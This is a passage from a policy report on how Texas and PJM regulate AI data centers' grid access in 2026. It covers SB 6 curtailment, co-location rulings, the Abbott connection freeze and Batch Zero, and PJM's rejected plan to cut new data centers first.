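| Monday, 6 p.m. | Expects a shortage on Tuesday evening and calls on the paid service | Runs normally | Runs normally |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | Warns customers with backup that an order may come | Tests generators and checks fuel | Runs normally |
| 6 p.m. | Declares an emergency; paid customers cut their use | Waits | Runs normally |
| 7 p.m. | Runs out of market services and orders customers with backup off the grid | Switches to generators and keeps computing | Runs normally on grid power |
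| 8 p.m. | Orders load shedding | Keeps computing | Saves its work and shuts down |
| 11 p.m. | Begins to restore customers | Keeps computing | Gets power back and restarts |
| Wednesday, 1 a.m. | Ends the emergency | Returns to grid power | Reaches full speed |

The site without backup loses five hours of computing, or 0.06% of a year, while the site with backup loses none, although it leaves the grid an hour earlier. SB 6 limits only the power a site takes from the grid, so a data center with enough generators and fuel can obey every order without pausing training.

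Fuel is the main difficulty in a long emergency. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the 500 MW site would need about 840,000 gallons a day, or around 100 tanker trucks. Operators commonly store a day or two of fuel, and an ice storm that causes a power shortage can also close the roads. Air permits may limit the generators too, because SB 6 does not allow a site to exceed its emissions limits. Sites with no grid connection avoid these orders, as explained in a later section on private power plants.

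### How much computing a cut costs

A simple formula gives the loss:

share of yearly compute lost = hours cut × fraction cut ÷ 8,760

A year has 8,760 hours. The fraction cut is the share of the site's computing that stops, so it is 0.2 for a site that keeps 80% of its servers running on its own generators.

The worst load shedding in Texas so far came during the winter storm of February 2021. It began shortly after 1 a.m. on February 15 and ended just before midnight on February 17, about 70 hours later. On the first day, ERCOT put the peak at about 10.5 GW. A later review by FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, put it at 20 GW. A data center with no backup that went without power for all 70 hours would have lost 0.8% of its computing for the year. ERCOT has ordered load shedding only three other times, each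 for less than a day. If a storm like that of 2021 came once every ten years, the average loss would be about 0.08% a year.

The duty mostly prevents data centers from making a shortage worse for other customers. If 10 GW of data centers had been running in Texas in 2021 and had switched to generators, they would have freed up half as much power as utilities eventually cut from everyone else. But the same data centers would also have added 10 GW to demand in the first place.

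| Hours cut per year | Loss if the site stops completely | Loss if it stops half its servers | Full days of computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (February 2021) | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 500 | 5.7% | 2.9% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 5.7% | 42 |

The days in the last column are calculated for a site that stops completely. The formula overstates the loss when a site lowers the power to each chip instead of switching chips off, because a modest cut in a chip's power reduces its speed by a smaller percentage. It understates the loss when cuts are short and frequent, because servers take time to restart. If 100 hours of cuts came in 25 four-hour blocks and each restart took two hours, the site would lose 150 hours, or 1.7% of the year.

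Running generators also costs less than leaving chips idle. At the Ohio section's figure of $10 billion a year for a 1 GW site, excluding electricity, each megawatt-hour of lost running time wastes about $1,140 of equipment and buildings. Diesel fuel at $4 a gallon costs about $280 per megawatt-hour generated. An owner who expected many hours of cuts would buy more generators, if it could get permits for them, and the fraction of computing cut would fall toward zero.

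### What longer cuts would require

SB 6 already covers an emergency like the February 2021 winter storm. But ERCOT can order cuts only after it has used up its market services, and shortages that severe are rare. To get 100 hours of cuts every year, legislators would have to change this condition, for example by letting ERCOT order cuts whenever reserves are low or a local line is overloaded. They would also have to repeal the cutoff date to cover data centers that connected before 2026.

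Some customers could face cuts on that scale without a new law if they agreed to them. In June 2026 the commission approved a process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies many large connection requests together. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes a path for customers who let ERCOT cut their use when local lines are full. Like other non-firm service, this path probably speeds up data centers overall, although the governor's freeze on new connections has since delayed Batch Zero.

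A rule requiring 500 hours of curtailment would amount to about four and a half hours on each of 110 weekdays, which goes well beyond emergencies. The legislature would have to make service to large customers non-firm and set a schedule of peak hours when those customers must be off.

Grid reliability would be a weak justification for requiring data centers to cut power use for 1,000 hours a year, or four hours every weekday, since Texas has plenty of power in most of those hours. Legislators would probably have to say openly that they wanted to limit computing. Data center companies would challenge the law in court, and many would build elsewhere before the case ended.

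All three versions would also need a ban on computing with backup power during a cut, because otherwise a site could start its generators and keep computing. Neither ERCOT nor the commission has authority over how a customer uses electricity it generates itself during a cut, so the ban would need a statute. The only step the commission can take on its own is to lower the 75 MW threshold for the connection standards, if it finds this necessary. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

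### Data centers beside power plants

Some developers want to build a data center next to an existing power plant and share its connection to the grid. The plant and the data center use one meter, which records only the difference between what the plant makes and what the data center uses. This can save years of waiting for new lines, but it takes away power that other customers were using.

Under SB 6, ERCOT has 120 days to study such an arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. If the commission misses the deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. When an emergency is approaching, the power plant must offer the grid at least as much controllable capacity as it did before the data center arrived.

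The commission gave its first approval in April 2026, to a data center that the developer Crusoe planned beside the Goodnight wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. E&E News' *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* reported a 5-0 vote and a condition that service could stop with an hour's notice or less. In July the commission decided a second case, on a further 260 MW that Crusoe was developing with Google behind the same wind farm. By then a separate company, Ensign, had taken over as the customer.

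White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes the dispute. The wind farm can produce at most 265.5 MW. ERCOT wanted both data centers, which together use 525.5 MW, to shut down completely within 30 minutes. The developers called this double counting because the first data center's duty to cut already equaled the wind farm's full output. They argued that SB 6 allowed the commission only to make up for the generation that had left the grid.

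An example shows why the commission sided with ERCOT. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW and both data centers are running at full load. They use all the wind power and draw another 325.5 MW from the grid. If only the first shuts down, the second still uses all the wind power and draws 60 MW from the grid. If both shut down, the grid gets the 200 MW, as it would if neither had been built.

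The developers' objections have some merit. A 260 MW data center with an ordinary grid connection does not have to cut its power use until ERCOT has run out of market services and orders it to, and it may sell its flexibility. Ensign's site must leave the grid as soon as ERCOT sends an emergency instruction, without pay, and may not join any paid program. The commission reasoned that developers accept these terms voluntarily in return for a faster connection. Crusoe warned that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and destroy unsaved work, and the commission gave the same answer. It conceded only that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

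These terms bind any later owner, and the parties must ask the commission to review them within three to five years. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggests that the order could be a template for other sites. If so, developers will need much more backup. A 1 GW data center sharing a connection with a 50 MW generator would need about 1 GW of backup, rather than 50 MW, to keep running through an emergency, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* (2026).

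Amazon wants to put up to 1,200 MW of data centers beside Comanche Peak, a 2,400 MW nuclear plant southwest of Fort Worth. According to Interconnection.fyi, the data centers would never use grid power, and Amazon would install enough generators to run all of them. Within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the nuclear plant would make its full output available to the grid and Amazon would switch to its generators. Amazon's computing loss under the formula would be zero while the fuel lasted.

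The commission must decide by December 12, 2026. Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* reports that ERCOT and the commission's staff both recommend approval with the 30-minute condition. ERCOT modeled the deal and found that it would reduce the state's reserve margin, its cushion of spare generating capacity, by less than one percentage point. The record has no official estimate of the effect on household bills, which may matter more because other customers would lose up to 1,200 MW of steady nuclear power whenever there is no emergency.

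### Data centers that drop off without warning

Data centers can also harm the grid by disconnecting too quickly. Lightning or failed equipment can briefly lower the voltage over a wide area. Data centers protect their servers by switching to batteries and generators within milliseconds, and many have similar settings, so a single fault can make dozens of sites disconnect together.

Power plants then produce more than customers are using. This raises both voltage and frequency, which operators hold close to 60 cycles per second. If either rises too far, other data centers and some power plants disconnect to protect their equipment. If enough plants disconnect, the surplus becomes a shortage, and a blackout can spread.

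In July 2024 a transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power almost at once, according to NERC's review, and operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. Losses in Texas could be larger. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) quotes Ricardo de Azevedo of ON.energy, who warned that a sudden loss of 2.6 GW in West Texas could bring down the whole region's grid. His company sells equipment that prevents such losses, but ERCOT also told the commission that without new requirements these events would grow and could make the grid unstable.

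On July 9, 2026, the commission voted 5-0 to require data centers and cryptocurrency mines to stay connected during, or "ride through", brief disturbances. The rules cover sites that ERCOT cleared to draw power on or after November 15, 2025. ERCOT may disconnect a site that fails to comply.

The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. For a 1 GW AI data center, that is $0.5 billion to $1 billion, or 1% to 2% of the site's cost. An AI company would pay that to open on time. Miners would find it much harder to pay, because their machines cost far less per megawatt than AI chips. The council's director, Jessi Goostree, argued that ERCOT should first have studied whether new power plants and the state's planned $33 billion of transmission lines would solve the problem.

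Industrial customers object more to the precedent than to the cost. They argue that ERCOT and the commission have no authority over retail customers. Katie Coleman, a lawyer for a group of large industrial users, told Webb that the group would sue if similar rules reached its members. Floyd Walker of the commission's staff replied that the rules govern equipment, much as a wiring code affects homeowners without regulating them. If a court rejected Walker's argument, it could strike down the ride-through rules, but the emergency cuts in SB 6 would be harder to challenge because the legislature wrote them into law.

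## Texas in 2026: a freeze on new data center connections

The Texas legislature took a session to pass SB 6, and the commission needed more than a year to turn most of it into rules. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data center connections with a two-page letter, and ERCOT complied the same afternoon. Four months later, large data centers in Texas still can't get approval to start drawing grid power.

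Abbott's stated aims were a reliable grid, affordable electricity, water for local communities and less nuisance for people living near the sites, not slower AI growth. In November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". Mesa (2026) recounts in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that his tone changed the next summer, when rural communities began to fight the projects.

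### Two pauses and an election

On June 10, 2026, Abbott told the commission to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). He also asked the commission and ERCOT what more they could do under existing law. Commission chairman Thomas Gleeson replied on July 17 that fuller regulation of the industry would need new legislation, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The legislature would not meet until January.

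Abbott's next letter, on August 3, ordered Gleeson and ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, to audit every data center in the connection process before any more could move forward, and to refuse a connection to any project that failed to comply. That afternoon, ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) said that ERCOT would not announce on August 7, as planned, how it had sorted developers' projects for Batch Zero, its first group study of large connection requests. Also on August 3, ERCOT stopped approving energization for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

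On September 21 Abbott added a second pause. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air permits and stormwater permits for construction sites, to issue neither to data center projects until the audit was complete. National Law Review (2026) noted that the order had no fixed end date.

Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Hinojosa had called the pause a scam and predicted that Abbott would lift it the day after the vote. On November 13 his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. By November 16 TCEQ was issuing permits again, with ERCOT's findings still almost four weeks away.

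Some news reports then said that Texas had unfrozen more than 1,800 data center projects. National Law Review points out that only the permit halt had ended, and that as of November 28 no public notice had lifted the pause on connections.

| Measure | What it stops | Began | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Zero pause | Final sorting of connection requests of 75 MW or more | August 3 | In force; ERCOT issued provisional results on September 3 |
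| Energization pause | Final approval for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to draw grid power | August 3 | In force, with no public notice ending it |
| Permit halt | State air and stormwater permits for data centers | September 21 | Ended between November 13 and 16 |
| Hinojosa's moratorium | New approvals, until new laws pass | Promised for January 19, 2027 | Not yet in force |

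ERCOT has to file two reports with the commission by December 10, one listing the projects still eligible for Batch Zero and the other covering community impacts. The commissioners plan to discuss both on December 17, the first obvious opportunity to end the connection pause.

### How Batch Zero sorts projects

ERCOT used to study large connection requests one after another. Each study depended on guesses about the projects ahead of it, so if one of those projects changed or dropped out, engineers might have to redo the work. Batch Zero replaces most of these separate studies with a single study of all eligible projects of 75 MW or more. It took effect on July 11, according to ERCOT's *Implementation of the Batch Zero Process (PGRR145/NPRR1325)* (2026). Abbott froze it less than a month later.

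Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most developers had until July 24 to post the security of $50,000 per megawatt required to get in. They also had to supply a computer model of how the site's equipment behaves during grid disturbances. ERCOT then puts each project in one of three groups.

Base load covers the most advanced projects, whose demand ERCOT takes as given when it studies other projects. Some of the ways to qualify require a developer to have ordered equipment that takes at least 18 months to deliver, signed binding construction contracts and told the utility to start building. Base load also includes sites that already draw power. Studied load covers projects that have met less demanding requirements, and the study determines how much power the grid can offer them and when. All other projects must wait for a later study.

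ERCOT still plans to deliver the study results by April 9, 2027, though it warned the commission in an August presentation that it might have to ask to move that date (ERCOT 2026). A project that passes must then go through a quarterly check of whether the grid stays stable as new sites and power plants come online. ERCOT can approve energization only after that check.

The audit changed the order of these steps more than their content. ERCOT had always planned to check developers' statements while the study was running. Abbott's order put the checks first, so ERCOT can't finalize its sorting until they are done. Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, argued that serious developers had little to fear. In *Texas Data Center Moratorium*, Kearl judged that half of the audit's questions were already part of the connection study, and thought the questions on tax breaks and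 community impact had no bearing on whether a site could connect safely.

ERCOT is running two audits with very different penalties. In the first, it is checking whether projects of 75 MW or more meet the Batch Zero requirements, and it will remove any project that gave materially false information or doesn't answer in time. In the second, it is asking data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more about tax breaks, water, noise and ownership. A developer that ignores the second audit will keep its place, and ERCOT will name it in a confidential version of the report, although Abbott's letter had called for refusing a connection to any project that did not comply.

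### A 474 GW queue and a 91 GW peak

Abbott justified the freeze mainly by the size of the queue. Developers had asked to connect about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centers, to a grid whose demand had reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22. A month later, ERCOT provisionally sorted the queue, which made its contents much clearer. The project counts and gigawatts in the table come from National Law Review, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

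| Group | Projects | Total | Average size | Share of record peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW | 73% |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | 809 MW | 140% |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW | 332% |

The three groups total 496.5 GW, slightly more than the August queue, but include only 735 projects, compared with a reported 1,800. The two counts evidently use different definitions of a project. The projects far enough along for the top group make up about 14% of the demand that Abbott cited and are much smaller on average than the others.

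Most of the reduction in the Texas queue probably happened before the governor acted. Bryan Clark of the law firm Bracewell said in August that developers had submitted about 205 GW for Batch Zero (Bracewell, 2026). ERCOT provisionally admitted 194.3 GW. If both figures are right, ERCOT turned away only about 11 GW, and most of the excluded projects had never applied. The July deadline for money and paperwork had already shrunk the queue, as the study fee and site requirement did at AEP Ohio.

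The 194.3 GW still overstates what Texas will have to supply. It equals BloombergNEF's forecast for installed data center capacity in the entire United States in 2035. Many developers were also less ready than they had implied in their applications. By August 20, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of their computer models and found about 18% acceptable on the first attempt.

Officials knew the queue was inflated. Gleeson had predicted in June that much of the requested demand would never reach Texas, as National Law Review notes, and Vegas had said in April that he expected less growth than the forecast implied. But Abbott's worry about reliability had some basis. If the base load group were all new and all built, it alone would add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's record, though some of it is already running and some is factories rather than data centers.

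### How much the freeze has delayed

Two days after the order, BloombergNEF estimated that the freeze could delay 49.8 GW of data center capacity, nearly 20% of all the capacity under development in the United States, according to POWER Magazine's *Batch Zero*. Utility Dive reports that BloombergNEF estimated up to $8 billion in lost revenue by the first quarter of 2027, assuming that 60% of the delayed capacity was for AI. BloombergNEF's highest cost estimate was $15 billion, according to Patel (2026) in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*.

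The 49.8 GW reflects how many projects the freeze touched. Most of them would not have opened in 2026 anyway, so it is a poor measure of how much computing the freeze has prevented so far. ERCOT's own count is more useful for that. Through the end of 2026, 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines had finished every step except the final approval. Their demand would reach 6,608 MW only after five years of growth.

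From this it is possible to make a rough estimate. If the 17 sites grew evenly, about 1.3 GW would have come on in the first year. Suppose that all of it was ready on August 3 and that the pause ends on December 17, 136 days later. The loss is then

1.3 GW × 136 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.5 GW for a full year,

or about 0.8% of a year's use of the 64.4 GW that US data centers had at the end of 2025. If the sites had been ready to use their entire 6.6 GW at once, the loss would be nearly 4%. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the 17 were not due to open until late in the year.

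The owners lose far more than that percentage suggests. At the Ohio section's figure of about $830 million a month for each gigawatt of idle equipment, leaving 1.3 GW idle for four and a half months costs nearly $5 billion. BloombergNEF's figure of $8 billion is of the same order of magnitude but covers a longer period.

Federal forecasters expected a bigger effect. On August 11 the US Energy Information Administration cut its forecast of growth in Texas electricity use in 2027 from 14% to 6% because of the freeze, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Texas Just Discovered It Has a Veto Over the AI Build* (2026). If Texas uses roughly 500 billion kilowatt-hours a year, those eight percentage points equal 40 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 4.6 GW running around the clock. The agency made that forecast eight days into the freeze, when nobody knew how long it would last.

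Much depends on whether the pause runs into 2027, when ERCOT expected 6 large sites totaling about 2 GW to energize in the first quarter and up to 17 more, totaling 6.9 GW, in the second. The commission let ERCOT keep these sites in its stability checks while the audit runs, so they could still open on time if they pass. Without that exception, paperwork alone would have made them miss their dates.

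### Which projects carried on

ERCOT's pause on energization does not apply to data centers below 75 MW, which local utilities approve. In April, 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 MW were waiting to connect, with a total demand of about 8.8 GW. Factories and other large customers could still energize. Data centers in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, could also energize, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) lists them among the likely exceptions.

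Sites under construction were also exempt if ERCOT had already approved their connection, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). The exemption left out sites that had their contracts, studies and wires but lacked the final approval, as the 17 finished sites did. Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) raised the question of whether banks had to keep lending to a half-built data center whose power supply had become uncertain.

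The Stargate campus in Abilene, the state's best-known AI site, kept growing during the freeze. Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings, equivalent to 618 MW, by September 10. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, three months into the freeze, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, concludes that the projects getting built are those with their own power and a customer.

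The August order did not cover data centers that never connect to the grid, but the September permit halt did, at least on paper, because a gas plant needs an air permit. This mattered a lot in Texas, where about half of planned data center capacity will generate at least some of its own power, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

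The permit halt was incomplete from the start. Within days of Abbott's letter, TCEQ mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centers, according to a report by two advocacy groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, which Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary replied that "No permits have been approved". The two groups also found that construction permits were still getting through. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* attributes this to an automated portal that had been left on. In October TCEQ suspended 17 construction permits, shut down its whole electronic filing system and required paper applications so that staff could review each one.

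The first permit after the halt appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site. Other developers are hurrying to get permits before Hinojosa takes office. Rystad Energy notes that some now have a reason to apply for stormwater permits earlier than needed, so they can clear land before a new pause. Announcing a freeze in advance can therefore bring some construction forward.

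### What legal power the freeze rested on

In the August letter, Abbott (2026) did not cite a law that allows a governor to stop connections. He gave three reasons for the audit: the queue was so large that it could endanger the grid, some data centers had failed to answer a survey of water and power use that the state budget law requires, and legislative hearings had raised questions about local impacts.

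ERCOT and the commission dealt with the legal formalities afterwards. ERCOT's own rules required it to sort the Batch Zero projects by August 7. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* explains that a commission rule lets ERCOT depart from such duties for good cause. ERCOT applied for three exceptions on August 10, and the commission granted them on August 20, nearly two weeks after ERCOT had missed the deadline. According to ERCOT's *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (2026), they covered the sorting deadline, the stability checks and the time for reviewing computer models. They did not cover the stop on energization, which ERCOT had reported to the commission only as an update. For the 17 finished sites, the freeze seems to have rested on the governor's letter and on ERCOT's ordinary control over the final approval.

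The letter was effective because the governor appoints the officials who received it, the utility commissioners who oversee ERCOT and the commissioners who run TCEQ. Local officials had no such power over the process. Hood County rejected two moratorium proposals in February after a state senator warned that the county lacked the legal authority to impose one. Hill County passed the state's first moratorium in May and rescinded it a month later, Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

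Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) reports that regulators conceded at a state House hearing on August 19 that they had no explicit authority over the community questions in the audit and would depend on voluntary answers. ERCOT had nonetheless heard from 93% of 465 projects by November 5, according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Companies that need ERCOT's approval to open have little to gain by refusing to answer, and several industry groups publicly offered to cooperate.

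The strongest objection came from the political right. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Data Center Audit Raises Executive Authority Questions* agrees that data centers should pay their own costs, but argues that only the legislature should make policy on this scale, with rules that apply to every large customer. It warns that a future governor could use the same method against oil and gas companies or gun makers. The objection is fair, because a governor stopped a lawful industry's connections within hours, without a hearing, a vote or a finding that any particular project was dangerous.

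The freeze was easy to start because it was justified as an audit, but that justification also limits how long it can last. Once ERCOT has checked the projects, the stated reason for holding up those that pass is gone. Abbott ordered regulators to refuse only projects that break existing requirements, so the freeze delays compliant data centers but doesn't turn them away. A longer freeze would need a new justification or a new law.

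### A standard contract and a possible second freeze

During the freeze, the commission was also preparing permanent terms for projects that eventually connect. On November 5 its staff proposed a standard contract between large customers and the utilities that connect them (Project No. 59999), with comments due on December 14. The commission is writing the contract under SB 6, and the proposed terms resemble AEP Ohio's tariff in several ways.

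The customer would pay the full cost of the equipment connecting its site and make a non-refundable contribution toward the transmission facilities. It would also be billed for a minimum demand based on the peak it contracts for. If the local utility doesn't own the transmission lines, the company that owns them would also sign the contract. The contract sets out what each party must do at every stage, and in some circumstances ERCOT could give the customer's reserved capacity to someone else.

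Two of the terms follow up on the audit. Every new contract would require customers to disclose their water and energy use, and would let ERCOT and the commission's staff check the answers. Disclosure was voluntary when regulators requested this information in August.

The staff also asked whether to forbid customers from assigning the contract to another company. A ban would hurt developers who secure a connection and then sell the site, a common business in Texas. It could also make construction loans harder to get, since lenders want the right to take over a project if the borrower fails. A ban would have little effect on the largest technology companies, which build for themselves and borrow on their own credit. For them, the contract would mostly make the connection process more predictable.

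Hinojosa takes office on January 19, a week after the legislature convenes. John Hall of the Houston Advanced Research Center says extending the moratorium is largely within the governor's authority (Texas Public Radio, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026). Her other promises, ending the industry's tax breaks and giving communities a say over new sites, need the legislature, where Democrats will control the House and Republicans the Senate. She has also said she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval (Energy News Beat, *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*).

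The two parties are closer on data centers than on most things. Senator Charles Perry filed SB 338 on November 12 with 15 joint authors, enough for a majority of the Senate. The bill would set rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax abatements from September 1, 2027. Hinojosa wants stronger protections. Her list includes requirements to hire union labor and a ban on non-disclosure agreements, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. If the two sides can't agree before the session ends on May 31, she will have to either drop the moratorium or keep it without the laws it was meant to wait for.

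Rystad Energy estimates that a new permit pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of data centers. If the pauses lasted another year, they would delay more than 10 GW, and the US would have about 170 GW installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW (4% less). Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030. Ordinary construction delays are a bigger obstacle, since they already push nearly a third of the US capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

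## PJM: the rejected plan to cut off data centers that bring no new power

Abbott could halt connections in Texas with a letter because Texas officials alone oversee most of the state's grid. PJM's grid covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, and FERC has to approve its rules. In August 2026 PJM asked FERC to let it cut power to new data centers before other customers in a shortage, unless the data centers had brought new generating capacity. FERC refused in October and left the states to decide who loses power first.

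PJM was trying to prevent blackouts and hold down household bills, not to slow AI. It also wanted data centers to keep connecting while power supply caught up with demand, so its plan was gentler on them than a rule making them wait to connect.

### How data centers raise everyone's bill

PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers, according to the proposal it filed with FERC on August 13 (PJM, 2026). Supply has grown much more slowly, rising by a net 1.3 GW between PJM's last two main auctions.

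Those auctions are part of PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. PJM forecasts the peak for a year that runs from June to May, adds a reserve, and accepts offers from plant owners, cheapest first, until it has enough. Every plant it accepts generally receives the same price. Utilities and retail suppliers pay that price according to their customers' share of the peak and pass the cost on to those customers.

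When data centers raise the demand forecast, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and the higher price applies to everyone. If data centers made up a fifth of demand and caused the whole price increase, other customers would still pay four-fifths of it.

The prices below come from *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (The Energy News Beat, 2026). The third column shows what each price comes to for a 500 MW site, excluding the site's share of the reserve.

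| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Yearly cost for a 500 MW site | Capacity PJM bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $5 million | Enough |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $49 million | Enough |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $60 million | Enough |
| 2027 | $333.44 (cap) | $61 million | 6.6 GW short |
| 2028 | $325.00 (cap) | $59 million | 6.8 GW short |

PJM's latest auction, in July 2026, left the region with a reserve margin of 14.4%, against a target of 20%. The yearly cost to customers was $16.4 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for the year that began in June 2024. FERC had agreed in April to extend the price cap, partly to limit volatility (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). The cap protects customers from higher prices, but it also limits what PJM can offer companies deciding whether to build power plants.

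A household that draws 3 kilowatts when the region's demand peaks would pay about $3 a month for capacity at the 2024 price and $25 at the 2025 price. That increase fits the one in New Jersey, where the state utility board named capacity prices as the main reason bills rose by $22.67 to $28.02 a month in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes a 75.5% rise in the region's power costs to data center demand.

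The same prices put real pressure on households but almost none on the AI companies whose data centers are causing the shortage. At the Ohio section's figure of $10 billion a year for a 1 GW site, a 500 MW site costs about $5 billion a year before electricity. Paying $59 million for capacity adds a little over 1%.

### What a new data center would have had to do

The plan covered any customer, data center or not, that began service after June 1, 2027 with peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. PJM would have counted affiliated buildings within a mile of each other as one site. Existing data centers were exempt, as were new ones in areas where the utility has left PJM's auction and supplies its own capacity.

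Suppose the 500 MW data center in Virginia opened in 2028. Its utility or power supplier could have brought enough new capacity to match its peak demand. PJM discounts a plant's rated output for the chance that it won't be running when needed. If PJM credited a gas plant with 80% of its rating, the site would need a 625 MW plant. The plant would have to sell its capacity in a PJM auction before it counted.

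PJM could also have covered the site through the Reliability Backstop Procurement, a one-time purchase of up to 6.8 GW of new supply that PJM proposed separately. A site with neither could still have connected, but its utility might have had to cut its power before other customers'.

PJM has no authority to disconnect an individual data center, so it would have made those cuts through utilities. As supplies ran low, it would have warned utilities to prepare, then ordered each utility area to reduce demand by a set number of megawatts. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, each area's reduction would have matched its share of the new large loads that had no new generation behind them. For example, if Dominion's area had 2,000 MW of the region's 5,000 MW of these loads, and PJM needed a 1,500 MW reduction, Dominion would have had to cut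 600 MW. The utility would then have chosen which customers to cut, under a plan approved by its state. A data center could have met its share by switching to backup generators.

PJM would have cut off these data centers only in years when its auctions had failed to buy enough capacity, and only when a shortage was close. The table gives a simplified order of steps, based on PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). The alert levels are the ones grid operators use nationally.

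| Alert level | Step | Who uses less grid power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rejected cuts | New large loads without new capacity |
| 1 | Pre-emergency reductions | Customers paid to cut back |
| 2 | Emergency reductions | More customers paid to cut back |
| 3 | Voltage reduction | Everyone, slightly |
| 3 | Load shedding | Whichever customers the utilities disconnect |

PJM would therefore have cut power to a data center without new capacity before calling on customers who had volunteered to cut back for money. According to Tom's Hardware, PJM offered the data centers an hourly payment in return, set at half the penalty rate it uses in grid emergencies, and they could waive this payment. Texas uses the opposite order under SB 6, which requires ERCOT to use up its market services before cutting off data centers.

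PJM also proposed to stop buying capacity for these loads. Starting with the year that begins in June 2029, it would have excluded them from the demand that sets the auction price. This was probably the most valuable part of the plan for households, because it would have kept new data centers from raising capacity prices. It would also have made the cuts necessary, because PJM would not have planned for enough power plants to serve those data centers at the peak.

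### How much it would have slowed data centers

A well-funded AI company could have afforded the plan. PJM capped the average price in its backstop purchase at $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, 500 MW of new capacity would cost about $100 million a year, or 2% of what the site costs before electricity. But power plants take years to build, so many sites would probably have opened without one and accepted the risk of power cuts. As in Texas, those cuts would have reduced computing only slightly, and not at all at a site with enough generators.

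The plan's bigger effect might have been to get more power plants built. Data center representatives told PJM that they needed to know the rules before signing contracts for new generation. PJM wanted the plan to give them a reason to sign, and its rejection removes that reason for now.

PJM's market monitor made a much tougher proposal, asking FERC to establish that PJM could turn away large loads it could not serve reliably. RTO Insider reported that FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, saying it was already considering the same issues in other cases. If PJM had been able to refuse data centers until its 6.8 GW gap closed, it might have held back new demand equal to about a tenth of the 64.4 GW that US data centers were using at the end of 2025. That would have significantly slowed AI growth, at least until developers built more plants or moved outside PJM.

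### From a 2025 idea to a 2026 filing

PJM first proposed something similar in August 2025 under the name "non-capacity-backed load". While the region was short of capacity, new large loads would have received no capacity commitment and would not have paid for one. Data center companies objected that PJM was singling them out. Utilities and state officials doubted that PJM had authority over retail customers. PJM then switched to a voluntary version, and in November 2025 its members failed to agree on any of the competing proposals.

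PJM's board then decided the matter itself on January 16, 2026, choosing an approach it called "connect and manage". Under it, data centers could connect before there was enough capacity for them but would face power cuts in a shortage. The same day, the governors of all 13 PJM states and a White House energy council published principles that called for protecting residential customers from higher capacity prices.

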